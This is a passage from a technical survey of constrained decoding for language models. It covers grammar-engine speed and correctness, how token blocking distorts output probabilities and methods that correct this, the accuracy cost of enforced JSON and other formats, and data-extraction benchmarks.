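| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

The first five rows use the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. OpenAI's row uses its own model, so it isn't directly comparable. For simple tool calls, constraints added only a few points, because the small model already got the format right 90% of the time. They helped much more with complex schemas, though even the best engine failed on most of the hard ones. Outlines did worse than using no engine on the GitHub schemas, largely because it ran out of time.

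OpenAI's figures are low because it refused schemas, not because its output violated them. It accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, and every output for those was valid. Google's Gemini was similarly cautious, accepting 86% of the tool-call schemas but only 8% of the easy GitHub ones. These results date from early 2025, so they are better evidence of the different strategies than of what each product supports now.

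A developer will notice when an engine rejects a schema, but may not notice when it accepts a schema and ignores part of it. Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, to check for both problems. XGrammar failed to prepare a schema in only 3 categories but let invalid outputs through in 38. Guidance failed to prepare one in 25 and let invalid outputs through in 1. Output from a permissive engine is still worth checking with an ordinary validator.

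Larger models also benefit from constraints. Li and colleagues measured how often tool calls matched their schemas. Without constraints, the rate was 22% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 67% for one with 8 billion and 52% for one with 70 billion. With XGrammar-2, every call the three models made matched its schema.

### Why measurements of speed disagree

Constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary decoding. After *med* in the "risk" example, the rest of the value is fixed, so an engine can write it without running the model. Guidance does this for field names, punctuation and other forced text. On the tool-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance, 15.4 with no engine and about 30 with either llama.cpp or Outlines. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

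Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a much larger slowdown in *When Correct Isn't Usable*. When they ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, constrained requests took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unconstrained ones. That seems to contradict the difference of 0.1 milliseconds per token measured for XGrammar.

The two figures measure different things. The XGrammar figure is the average time per token, while Galeone and colleagues compared the time for complete requests with a baseline in which the model answered freely, without format instructions. That time also depends on preparation and on how much the model writes. If each token took only 1.6% longer, as with XGrammar, the constrained answers would have to be about 3.5 times as long to explain even the smallest slowdown Galeone and colleagues found.

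The JSON format itself doesn't require answers that long. When Galeone and colleagues used a carefully tuned prompt to ask for the same JSON without constraints, requests took 0.71 to 1.06 times as long as the baseline. Preparation is also an unlikely cause, because every problem used the same simple format, which an engine can prepare once. It is more plausible that the constrained model, without a good prompt, kept writing until it reached the length limit, or that the engine was slow. Galeone and colleagues name the serving software, vLLM, but not its grammar engine. The choice of engine can make a difference this large. On one server with the same Llama model, Dong and colleagues measured 44.2 milliseconds per token with Outlines and 6.8 with XGrammar.

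The fairest comparison with the GSM8K result is Li and colleagues' test of complete tool-calling requests. XGrammar-2 slowed those requests by at most 6% compared with unconstrained decoding. The original XGrammar took about seven times as long as XGrammar-2 in the same test, mainly because it had to prepare many new grammars. A current engine should therefore add little delay, but a developer can confirm this only by timing complete requests with the schemas and prompts the system will use.

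### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, so the partial text often has gaps. Ordinary constrained decoding engines can't check this text because their automata must read every character from the beginning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in an earlier solution in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*: it treated each gap as if it could hold any number of tokens. Suppose a model writing a C program has produced "for (", a one-token gap and ")". A valid "for" loop needs at least two semicolons inside the brackets, which usually take two tokens. The earlier method would accept the closing bracket anyway, and the program could then never become valid.

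Their own method, LAVE, uses the fact that a diffusion model predicts probabilities for all the blank positions at once:

1. The model proposes a token for one position.
2. LAVE fills the gaps before the last written token in ten different ways, drawn from the model's own predictions.
3. An Earley parser checks whether any of the ten texts could be the beginning of a valid output.
4. If at least one could, LAVE accepts the token. Otherwise the model proposes another.
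5. After five rejections in a row, LAVE replaces the text so far with the last version that passed the check, and continues from there.

LAVE can wrongly reject a token if none of the ten fillings produces a valid text. In a preliminary test on C++ programs with about a fifth of their tokens blanked out, ten fillings were enough to recognise 97% to 98% of the texts that could still become valid.

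Constrained decoding raised one 8-billion-parameter diffusion model's share of valid outputs from 85.4% to 99.5% for JSON and from 74.2% to 90.9% for C++. Averaged over four models, it increased generation time by 3% for JSON but about 27% for C++, although Zhang and colleagues call the added time negligible. It cut generation time for chemical formulas by more than half, because the models no longer added explanations around the formula. Every output that was still invalid had reached the 256-token limit, often after repeating spaces or line breaks that the grammar allowed.

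## How blocking tokens changes the probabilities of the answers that remain

Besides constrained decoding, a system can get valid output through rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, then checks each finished output and discards the invalid ones. Both methods return only valid outputs, but the probability of a given output can differ greatly between them.

### An example with two valid outputs

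Suppose a format permits only two outputs, "A x" and "B y". The model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A, it writes x 1% of the time and something invalid the other 99%. After B, it always writes y. Without constraints, the probability of "A x" is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the probability of "B y" is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The remaining 89.1% of outputs are invalid.

Rejection sampling keeps the two valid outputs in their original ratio, so the share of "A x" is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. Token blocking permits both A and B at the first position, because each can begin a valid output, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. It blocks everything except x only after the model has picked A, so the share of "A x" is 90%.

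| Output | Free sampling | Rejection sampling | Token blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| B y | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |
| Invalid | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |

A model may start to write "New York" in a field that accepts only New Zealand and Peru. After "New", the engine can permit only "Zealand", even if nearly all of the model's valid answers would have been Peru without the constraint.

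Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* using Mixtral, an open model. When they asked it for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time without constraints. They then applied a grammar that accepted only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. With token blocking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because every string that started with 0 had to become 00000.

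### How feasible mass governs the distortion

At each position, blocking divides the probability of every permitted token by the feasible mass α, the permitted tokens' combined probability. For a complete valid output of T tokens, the divisions multiply:

P(output with blocking) = P(output without blocking) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

For "A x", the feasible mass is 1 at the first position and 0.01 at the second, so its probability rises from 0.009 to 0.9. For "B y", the feasible mass is 1 at both positions, so its probability does not change. Rejection sampling divides both original probabilities by 0.109, the total probability of a valid output.

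Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, use feasible mass to measure how far blocking moves a model from its free behaviour. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They show that each position adds log(1/α) to it. The total for a whole output is the average, over outputs generated with blocking, of

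log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T)

In the example, the divergence is 0.9 × log 100, or about 4.1 using natural logarithms. Some divergence is unavoidable, because any method that never returns an invalid output must differ from free sampling. The minimum is log(1/0.109), or about 2.2, which rejection sampling achieves. The remaining 1.9 comes from blocking one token at a time.

A low feasible mass therefore doesn't always change which valid answer is most likely. If every valid output starts with an opening brace and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.01, the brace adds 4.6 to the divergence. But blocking the other tokens divides every valid output's probability by the same 0.01, so their relative probabilities stay the same. These change only when the feasible mass differs between paths, as it does after A and after B.

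Reddy and colleagues argue that forcing the model to start with a brace can still do harm, because the model must then answer after text it would rarely have written. Rejection sampling would not avoid this, because its valid samples start with the same brace.

### Why a permitted right answer cannot lose probability

The same formula leads to a more reassuring result. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has already finished its reasoning and is about to write its final answer. The prompt and the reasoning are the same with and without constraints, and the format permits the right answer. Then:

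1. Blocking divides the probability of the right answer by the product of the feasible masses along its path.
2. Each feasible mass is a probability, so it is at most 1, and so is the product.
3. Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 can't make the probability smaller.

The probability rises if the engine blocks a token that the model might have chosen at any point along that path. Otherwise, the probability stays the same.

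In the two-output example, blocking raises the probability of "A x" from 0.9% to 90% and leaves "B y" at 10%. The theorem is compatible with this distortion because it compares blocking only with a single free sample, where an invalid output counts as a failure. Blocking never does worse than that, but if "B y" is right, it does much worse than rejection sampling, which would return "B y" 92% of the time.

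An answer can often take several forms, so the condition that the format permits the right answer has to cover every form the model might write. Suppose a model writes "0.5" 40% of the time, "1/2" 40% of the time and "7" the rest of the time. If either form of one half is acceptable, the model is right 80% of the time. If "1/2" is three tokens, a format that permits only decimals and whole numbers lowers this to 40%. The engine permits the "1", because a whole number can start with it, and blocks only the slash that follows, so every output that would have been "1/2" becomes a wrong number. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where models wrapped their JSON in the marks that display text as code. A developer who would accept such output has to write a schema that permits it.

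The theorem also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself. Suppose that A and B are now first steps in the model's reasoning, and that every line of reasoning except "A x" leads to the right answer. The model is then right 99.1% of the time without constraints, but 10% of the time if the format permits only "A x" and "B y". Nguyen and colleagues accept that such constraints have unpredictable effects in general, because they may remove good reasoning, bad reasoning or both.

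Greedy decoding doesn't sample, because it always takes the most probable permitted token. If unconstrained greedy decoding would have written a permitted right answer, each token of that answer was already the most probable one and remains so after the engine blocks others, so the answer doesn't change. This applies to most of the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, which used greedy decoding. But greedy decoding can also make the distortion worse. In the example, it returns "A x" every time, so the probability of "B y" falls from 10% to zero.

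### Restoring the proportions

Rejection sampling gives the correct proportions, but it needs more attempts when fewer free outputs are valid. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of a valid output. That average is about nine in the example, and it would be a thousand if only one free output in a thousand were valid.

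To get the same proportions in a single attempt, the decoder would have to look ahead. Park and colleagues call this problem grammar-aligned decoding. The correct probability of the next token is proportional to

P(token) × P(a free continuation after that token ends in a valid output)

The second factor is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the products are 0.009 and 0.1, the same ratio that rejection sampling gives. Ordinary blocking in effect sets the second factor to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is. Computing the factor exactly is impractical for a real model because it depends on every possible continuation.

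Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from experience, with an algorithm called ASAp:

1. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every permitted beginning, so the first sample is the same as with ordinary blocking.
2. After each sample, it works backwards through the text and lowers the estimates according to how much probability the engine blocked along the way.
3. It uses the new estimates for the next sample.

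If the first sample in the example is "A x", ASAp records that only 1% of the continuations after A are valid. From the second sample on, it returns "B y" 92% of the time.

Real grammars have far more paths, and results on them were mixed. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per task from Mistral-7B, another open model. On one string-manipulation task, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times and ordinary blocking did so 12 times. On another, ASAp was correct 69 times and blocking 363 times. On that second task, ASAp was still far from the correct proportions, while blocking happened to favour the most likely output. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp progresses slowly because it must encounter each error before it can exclude it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

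Loula and colleagues correct the proportions across a group of samples instead. The simplest version, importance sampling, generates many outputs with ordinary blocking and weights each one by the product of its feasible masses. Out of 100 samples in the example, about 90 would be "A x" with a weight of 0.01 each, and 10 would be "B y" with a weight of 1 each. The total weights are 0.9 and 10, so "B y" again gets 92% of the total. But weighting can't restore an output that was never sampled, and with five samples there is a 59% chance that none is "B y".

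Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights to a set of partial outputs, called particles, and updates the weights as it extends the particles. When the weights become too uneven, it drops particles with low weights and copies those with high ones. The weights can also reflect checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as executing part of a program on a test case.

Loula and colleagues tested this method on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. With this method, small open models outperformed models more than eight times their size. It also beat approaches that applied the constraints only to finished outputs, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles. Part of the gain came from the extra checks rather than from correcting the proportions, but the methods that performed best also came closest to the correct proportions. The model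 still has to generate every particle, so ten particles need roughly ten times the computation of one output, although a server can process them together.

### Learning the correction in advance

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid repeated sampling at run time by training a small predictor beforehand. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record whether each one is valid. The predictor, called SHIM, learns to estimate the chance that the output will end up valid, given the candidate token and the parser's current state, which the engine already tracks. During generation, the decoder multiplies each permitted token's probability by this estimate.

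They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for formulas that operate on strings of bits. These are the averages over the 14 grammars, using the simpler of two predictors that read the parser's state:

| Method | KL divergence from the correct proportions | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Token blocking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, at most 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM | 0.038 | 2.52 |

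SHIM came closer than blocking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also slightly faster, which Özgü and colleagues attribute to avoiding choices that force long endings. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage, since Park and colleagues found that it could converge slowly even over 2,000 samples, but more samples would have made ASAp even slower. On a full grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, *The Parser Already Knows* reports about 84 minutes for one ASAp sample and 3 to 4 seconds for SHIM.

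SHIM was less consistent on SQL, where it improved on blocking for three of four queries but did worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables. It also needs new training data for each grammar, which would be hard to collect if the model rarely wrote valid outputs on its own. Özgü and colleagues measured only how closely the proportions matched, not whether more of the answers were right.

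### Writing a draft first

The corrections described so far try to match the proportions that rejection sampling would give, so they can't help if a model's valid outputs are mostly wrong. In draft-conditioned decoding, proposed by Reddy and colleagues, the model first answers freely, then writes the required format with that draft in its input. After a draft that ends with "the answer is 14", both the opening brace and the number 14 become more likely, so the engine blocks less probability.

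A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 39.0% of grade-school maths problems correctly and in the required format with a draft, compared with 15.2% with ordinary constrained decoding. Average accuracy across six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The second pass increased total running time on MATH500 by 36% for the 1-billion-parameter model and by 13% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

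Higher feasible mass probably explains only part of this gain. Across individual drafts, Reddy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between feasible mass and a correct final answer. But a comparison between models on MATH500 doesn't show the same pattern:

| Model | Feasible mass without and with a draft | Accuracy without and with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 0.46, 0.82 | 6.6%, 12.6% |
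| Qwen, 1.5B | 0.67, 0.78 | 13.0%, 32.6% |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.80, 0.92 | 41.4%, 52.8% |

The Llama model had by far the largest increase in feasible mass, but a much smaller gain in accuracy than the other two models. A draft also lets the model reason without format constraints, which could raise accuracy regardless of feasible mass.

The final output depends heavily on the draft. In tests with four models, the second pass corrected a wrong draft at most 3.3% of the time, and it made wrong between 16% and 27% of the drafts that were already right. Sampling several drafts helps, but majority voting worked better than choosing the draft with the highest feasible mass. With five drafts per problem, Reddy and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reached 50.0% on MATH500 with majority voting and 47.0% with feasible mass.

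## Whether a required format makes answers less accurate

If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, blocking tokens can't make a correct answer that the format permits less likely. But a required format often changes both. A prompt that asks for JSON gives the model extra instructions, and a model that has to fill in fields may reason less than one that writes freely. Asking for a format and enforcing it can therefore each reduce accuracy, and early studies did not clearly distinguish these effects.

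### How the dispute began

Tam and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter format requirements reduced accuracy more. The company dottxt replied in a blog post, *Say What You Mean* (2024), that the comparison was unfair because the prompts for free and structured answers were not equivalent. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, on dylancastillo.co, criticized that reply for covering only one model and set out to repeat the tests on GPT-4o-mini as well.

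The models in that exchange are now old. Later studies have settled much of the argument by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only whether the format was enforced.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran this comparison on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered competition maths, graduate science and logic questions freely, then with a prompt that asked for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. With a prompt that included both the grammar and examples, asking for the format cost 3.9 percentage points on average and enforcing it cost another 1.6. Averages over all three versions of the prompt were similar:

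| Condition | Accuracy | Valid output |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Of the questions that the models got right when answering freely, they got about 24% wrong when asked for a format. Accuracy fell by only four points overall, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases. Length seems to matter, because right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. This pattern was the same whether or not the format was enforced.

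Newer closed models mostly avoided the loss. When Lee and colleagues asked for a format, average accuracy rose by one to three points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, but fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. Enforcing JSON was also harmless for the three newer models, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths when it had to write XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its structured-output training had focused on JSON.

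Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable verdict on enforcement. They tested ten open models, with an eleventh to convert free answers in some experiments, and kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without constraints. They also separated three kinds of constraint:

- A format constraint fixes the layout but allows any text as the answer.
- A validity constraint adds known facts about the answer, for example that it is a whole number.
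- A reasoning constraint fixes part of the reasoning, such as its opening words.

One of their tasks was to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely and then wrote a short JSON record, with these results:

| Model | No enforcement | Format enforced | Format and length enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
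| Qwen3, 8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The largest gain that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to validity constraints, 17.4 points for Llama 3, came entirely from requiring exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". The length rule made it add the missing letter. Few real tasks come with so much information about the answer. On grade-school maths, where the rule only required a non-negative whole number, format and validity constraints together added between two and seven points for eight of nine models. Some of that gain came from turning 28.00 into the expected 28.

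Constraints on reasoning were less dependable. Nguyen and colleagues made models begin their reasoning with an instruction to think step by step. On competition problems from 2026, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3% for one Qwen model and fell from 62.2% to 55.6% for another. Results varied by about three to six points between runs, so neither change is firm evidence of an effect.

### Two ways of scoring the same output

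Lee and colleagues found a small loss from enforcing a format and Nguyen and colleagues found gains, but much of this disagreement comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they looked for the answer even in output that broke the format. Nguyen and colleagues counted such output as wrong, including valid JSON wrapped in code-formatting marks. Under their rule, Gemma 2 scored 0% on grade-school maths when they only asked for JSON and 86.7% when they enforced it. Without enforcement, only 0.2% of its outputs were in the expected format.

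In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) reports both kinds of score for the same outputs. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered short synthetic problems. The prompt either asked for JSON or came with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer.

| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, whether or not the output was valid | 19.7% | 11.0% |
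| Right answer in usable output | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the format lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on the lenient measure, which counts all right answers, and by one point on the strict measure, which counts only usable ones. The two measures differed most on two-step arithmetic, where the share of right answers fell from 32.2% to 5.3% but the share of usable right answers rose from 3.3% to 5.3%. The strict score matters more to a developer whose program reads the output directly, unless the program could repair the invalid records. The last row shows a serious drawback under either measure, because a program can detect and retry an invalid record but will usually accept a valid one with a wrong answer.

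### How much room the schema leaves for reasoning

An answer-only schema is especially risky on problems that need several steps, because the model has nowhere to write the steps, and each written step would give it another pass through its network. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a grammar with a finite set of outputs and no room for reasoning limits a model to a class of problems called TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input.

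A schema can also ask for too much. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models the hardest problems from a competition maths set and asked for records of increasing complexity, without enforcing any of them:

| Requested output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| One reasoning field and an answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
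| Separate steps and an answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Long nested record | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when it was asked for the answer alone, and adding one reasoning field restored it. The other two models lost little or no accuracy with the answer-only request, possibly because they could still reason before writing the record. The long record reduced accuracy for all three models.

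Haiku lost accuracy in that last row but not in Lee and colleagues' study, and the two studies differ mainly in schema and token limit. Lee and colleagues used short schemas, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and Haiku also did well on the equivalent schema in Fan's test. Fan's long schema ran to 1,774 characters and repeated much of the work, and Haiku reached the 2,048-token response limit on 49% of problems. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, accuracy with the long schema recovered to 84.0%, compared with 88.7% for free text.

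GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit, so running out of tokens doesn't explain its loss of accuracy. Fan also gave it a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. Accuracy was 62.3% with a minimal prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the long JSON schema. The extra instructions therefore lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 19.4.

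Fan's explanation for these differences is that a model that finds the problem easy has capacity left to handle the format, while one near its limit doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 93% on the long schema seemed to support this, but two later reruns gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, since the other conditions stayed stable. That may be right, but the best evidence that a strong model is unaffected by the format is still in doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only with JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

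Other work also suggests that the effect varies with the model and the task. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested constrained decoding on 11 models. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, often improved. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, often did worse at generating text but held steady on classification. Schall and de Melo found that constrained models needed adapted prompts and enough examples, so poorly matched prompts may explain part of this loss as well. Fan, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

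### Small models and a result that doesn't fit

Small models don't always lose accuracy. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, compared five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt. The content scores were:

| Model | No enforcement | Enforced with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 87.1% | 94.3% |
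| Llama 3.2, 1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 92.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With the format enforced, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model beat the unconstrained model three times its size, though the larger model gained just as much from enforcement. Many of the original failures were simple, such as a price written as text instead of a number. Enforcement fixed these but could not make a model add a missing function call. Each task accounts for about seven points, so the large Llama gains come from only a few tasks.

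Chavan's gains and Ray's losses are compatible because copying a price from a receipt takes little reasoning compared with arithmetic. In Ray's tests, the two Qwen models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points by the lenient measure, but SmolLM2 improved because it followed the format poorly without enforcement.

Another of Ray's results is harder to reconcile with the rest. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar records. Every record was valid whether the prompt asked for JSON or the engine enforced the same format, but the share of correct records fell from 91.5% with prompting to 48.0% with enforcement. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting.

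The 43.5-point loss conflicts with the theorem and the matched experiments of Nguyen and colleagues. If the model was already writing only permitted text, the engine had almost nothing to block and accuracy should have stayed nearly the same, so something else must have changed. The validator may have accepted fields in any order and with any spacing while the engine allowed only one arrangement, so that a record could pass the validator even though the engine would have blocked it during generation. A difference in prompts or a fault in the serving software could also be responsible. The loss is a good reason to test a setup before using it, but it is weak evidence about constrained decoding in general.

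### Valid records with wrong values

Companies often use structured output to extract data from documents, where the answer is already in the text and the main difficulty is finding and copying it correctly. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, gave six models 35 PDF documents and schemas with up to 369 fields. They first put the schema in the prompt, then repeated the test with each provider's structured output mode. These are the shares of fields that four of the models got right:

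| Model | Credit agreements: requested, enforced | Research papers: requested, enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9%, 70.0% | 0.0%, 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8%, 83.1% | 6.2%, 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6%, 88.5% | 5.2%, 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4%, 83.8% | 47.9%, 54.2% |

GPT-5 did worse on credit agreements when the format was enforced, which is the result most unfavourable to enforcement. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following the grammar may compete with attention to the document. But the drop was only 22 fields across ten agreements of 13 fields each, so two badly handled agreements could account for it. With enforcement, the newer GPT-5.2 improved slightly on the same agreements, and all four models improved on research papers, where they had often failed to write the long citation lists as valid JSON without it.

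The larger problem was that providers rejected some schemas. On résumés, the models produced valid records in 26 of 42 attempts with the schema in the prompt, but none in structured output mode, because every provider rejected the schema. Across the whole benchmark, structured output mode lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. On financial reports with 369 fields, no model produced a valid record with either method.

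Valid output can still contain many wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on text passages, text from scanned pages and meeting transcripts, with the schema in the prompt. In the combined results, every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On text passages alone, the best model got 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 wrote valid JSON for 99.97% of the text questions, but only 48.6% of its records were right in every field.

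The scoring was strict, so an answer of "United States" got no credit where the key had "American". But some errors were real and hard to notice. In one meeting, participants discussed customers aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35", which also fits the schema.

Singh and colleagues also enforced the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts. Since invalid records scored zero, a change in validity alone would change the accuracy. Dividing accuracy by the share of valid records gives a rough estimate of accuracy among the valid ones:

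| Model | Valid: requested, enforced | Values right: requested, enforced | Values right among valid records: requested, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 95.6% | 23.7%, 27.0% | 27.6%, 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.3%, 86.9% | 19.0%, 21.2% | 24.6%, 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9%, 80.8% | 18.0%, 17.3% | 20.7%, 21.4% |

By this estimate, enforcing the format hardly affected how well the models read the transcripts. It did change the number of usable records, which fell for GPT-5.4.

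### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If a required format lowers accuracy by cutting the reasoning short, the remedy is to let the model reason before it answers. There are three common ways to do this.

The simplest way to limit any loss of accuracy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. The model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. CRANE, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, applies a similar idea to grammars that would otherwise allow only an answer. Fan describes it as adding rules that permit reasoning while keeping the grammar's guarantees.

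A second option is to generate an answer without format constraints in one pass and a formatted answer in a second, as Reddy and colleagues do with their drafts. A different model can do the second pass.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposed the third way, which is to switch modes within one pass. The model reasons freely until it generates a trigger token, such as the one that normally ends its output. The engine then enforces the schema while the model writes the record with its reasoning still in context.

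Nguyen and colleagues compared all three in their later experiments, with format and validity constraints switched on:

| Model and task | Reasoning field | Two passes | Switch in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B, grade-school maths | 71.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B, last letters | 2.0% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B, grade-school maths | 90.9% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3, 8B, last letters | 79.6% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
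| Qwen3.5, 9B, grade-school maths | 91.9% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B, last letters | 88.9% | 91.6% | 92.8% |

Reasoning inside JSON worked very poorly for Llama 3 on the letter task but best for Qwen3, so a reasoning field is worth testing before trying anything more elaborate. Switching from free text to constrained output within one pass did about as well as using two passes, or better, and added fewer than 15 tokens. This requires an inference engine that can switch modes during generation, which a developer using a closed model may not have.

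Two passes work with any model. Lee and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found that two passes significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted answer in 42 and worsened it in 2. Two passes used roughly twice as many tokens. Having the model write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11.

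Two passes also helped with writing. When Qwen3-32B wrote directly in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 6.8 points, and the loss barely changed when the judge saw the text without the markup. Thinking first did not remove the loss, but writing freely and converting to LaTeX afterwards reduced it to 0.5 points.

### Field names, permitted values and the choice of format

Field names also affect the answer, because the model writes each name before the value that follows it. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this by changing the name of the reasoning field. The neutral name was "steps", and the alternative was "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The rest of the schema stayed the same. Results on grade-school maths for three of the seven models were:

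| Model | "steps" throughout | Instruction in the enforced name only | Instruction in the enforced name and the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.8% |

In the middle column, the prompt still described the field as "steps", so the engine forced the model to write a name that differed from the one in the prompt. Both Llama models did worse with that mismatch and better when the two names agreed. Using the instruction in both places beat the neutral name for six of the seven models on grade-school maths and for six of seven on harder competition problems, although many of the differences on the competition problems were too small to rule out chance. The field name in the schema should therefore match the one in the prompt, and a name that gives an instruction is worth trying.

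The permitted values can matter as much as the names. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but allowed only substitutes for those two words, such as "favorable" and "disappointing". Accuracy for one Qwen model fell from 92.6% to 83.4%. A list of options should use the words the model would naturally choose, and a program can translate them afterwards if the database needs different ones.

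If the receiving program accepts more than one format, each is worth testing. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues had 13 open models extract names and other details from text using JSON, XML or simple key-value pairs. The choice of format changed the F1 score by 2 to 46 points. F1 here combines the share of extracted items that were correct with the share of correct items that the model found.

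## How a system decides whether to answer

When neither a schema nor a step scorer can prevent a wrong answer, a system can still avoid the error by declining to answer, if it can estimate which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Coverage and selective risk

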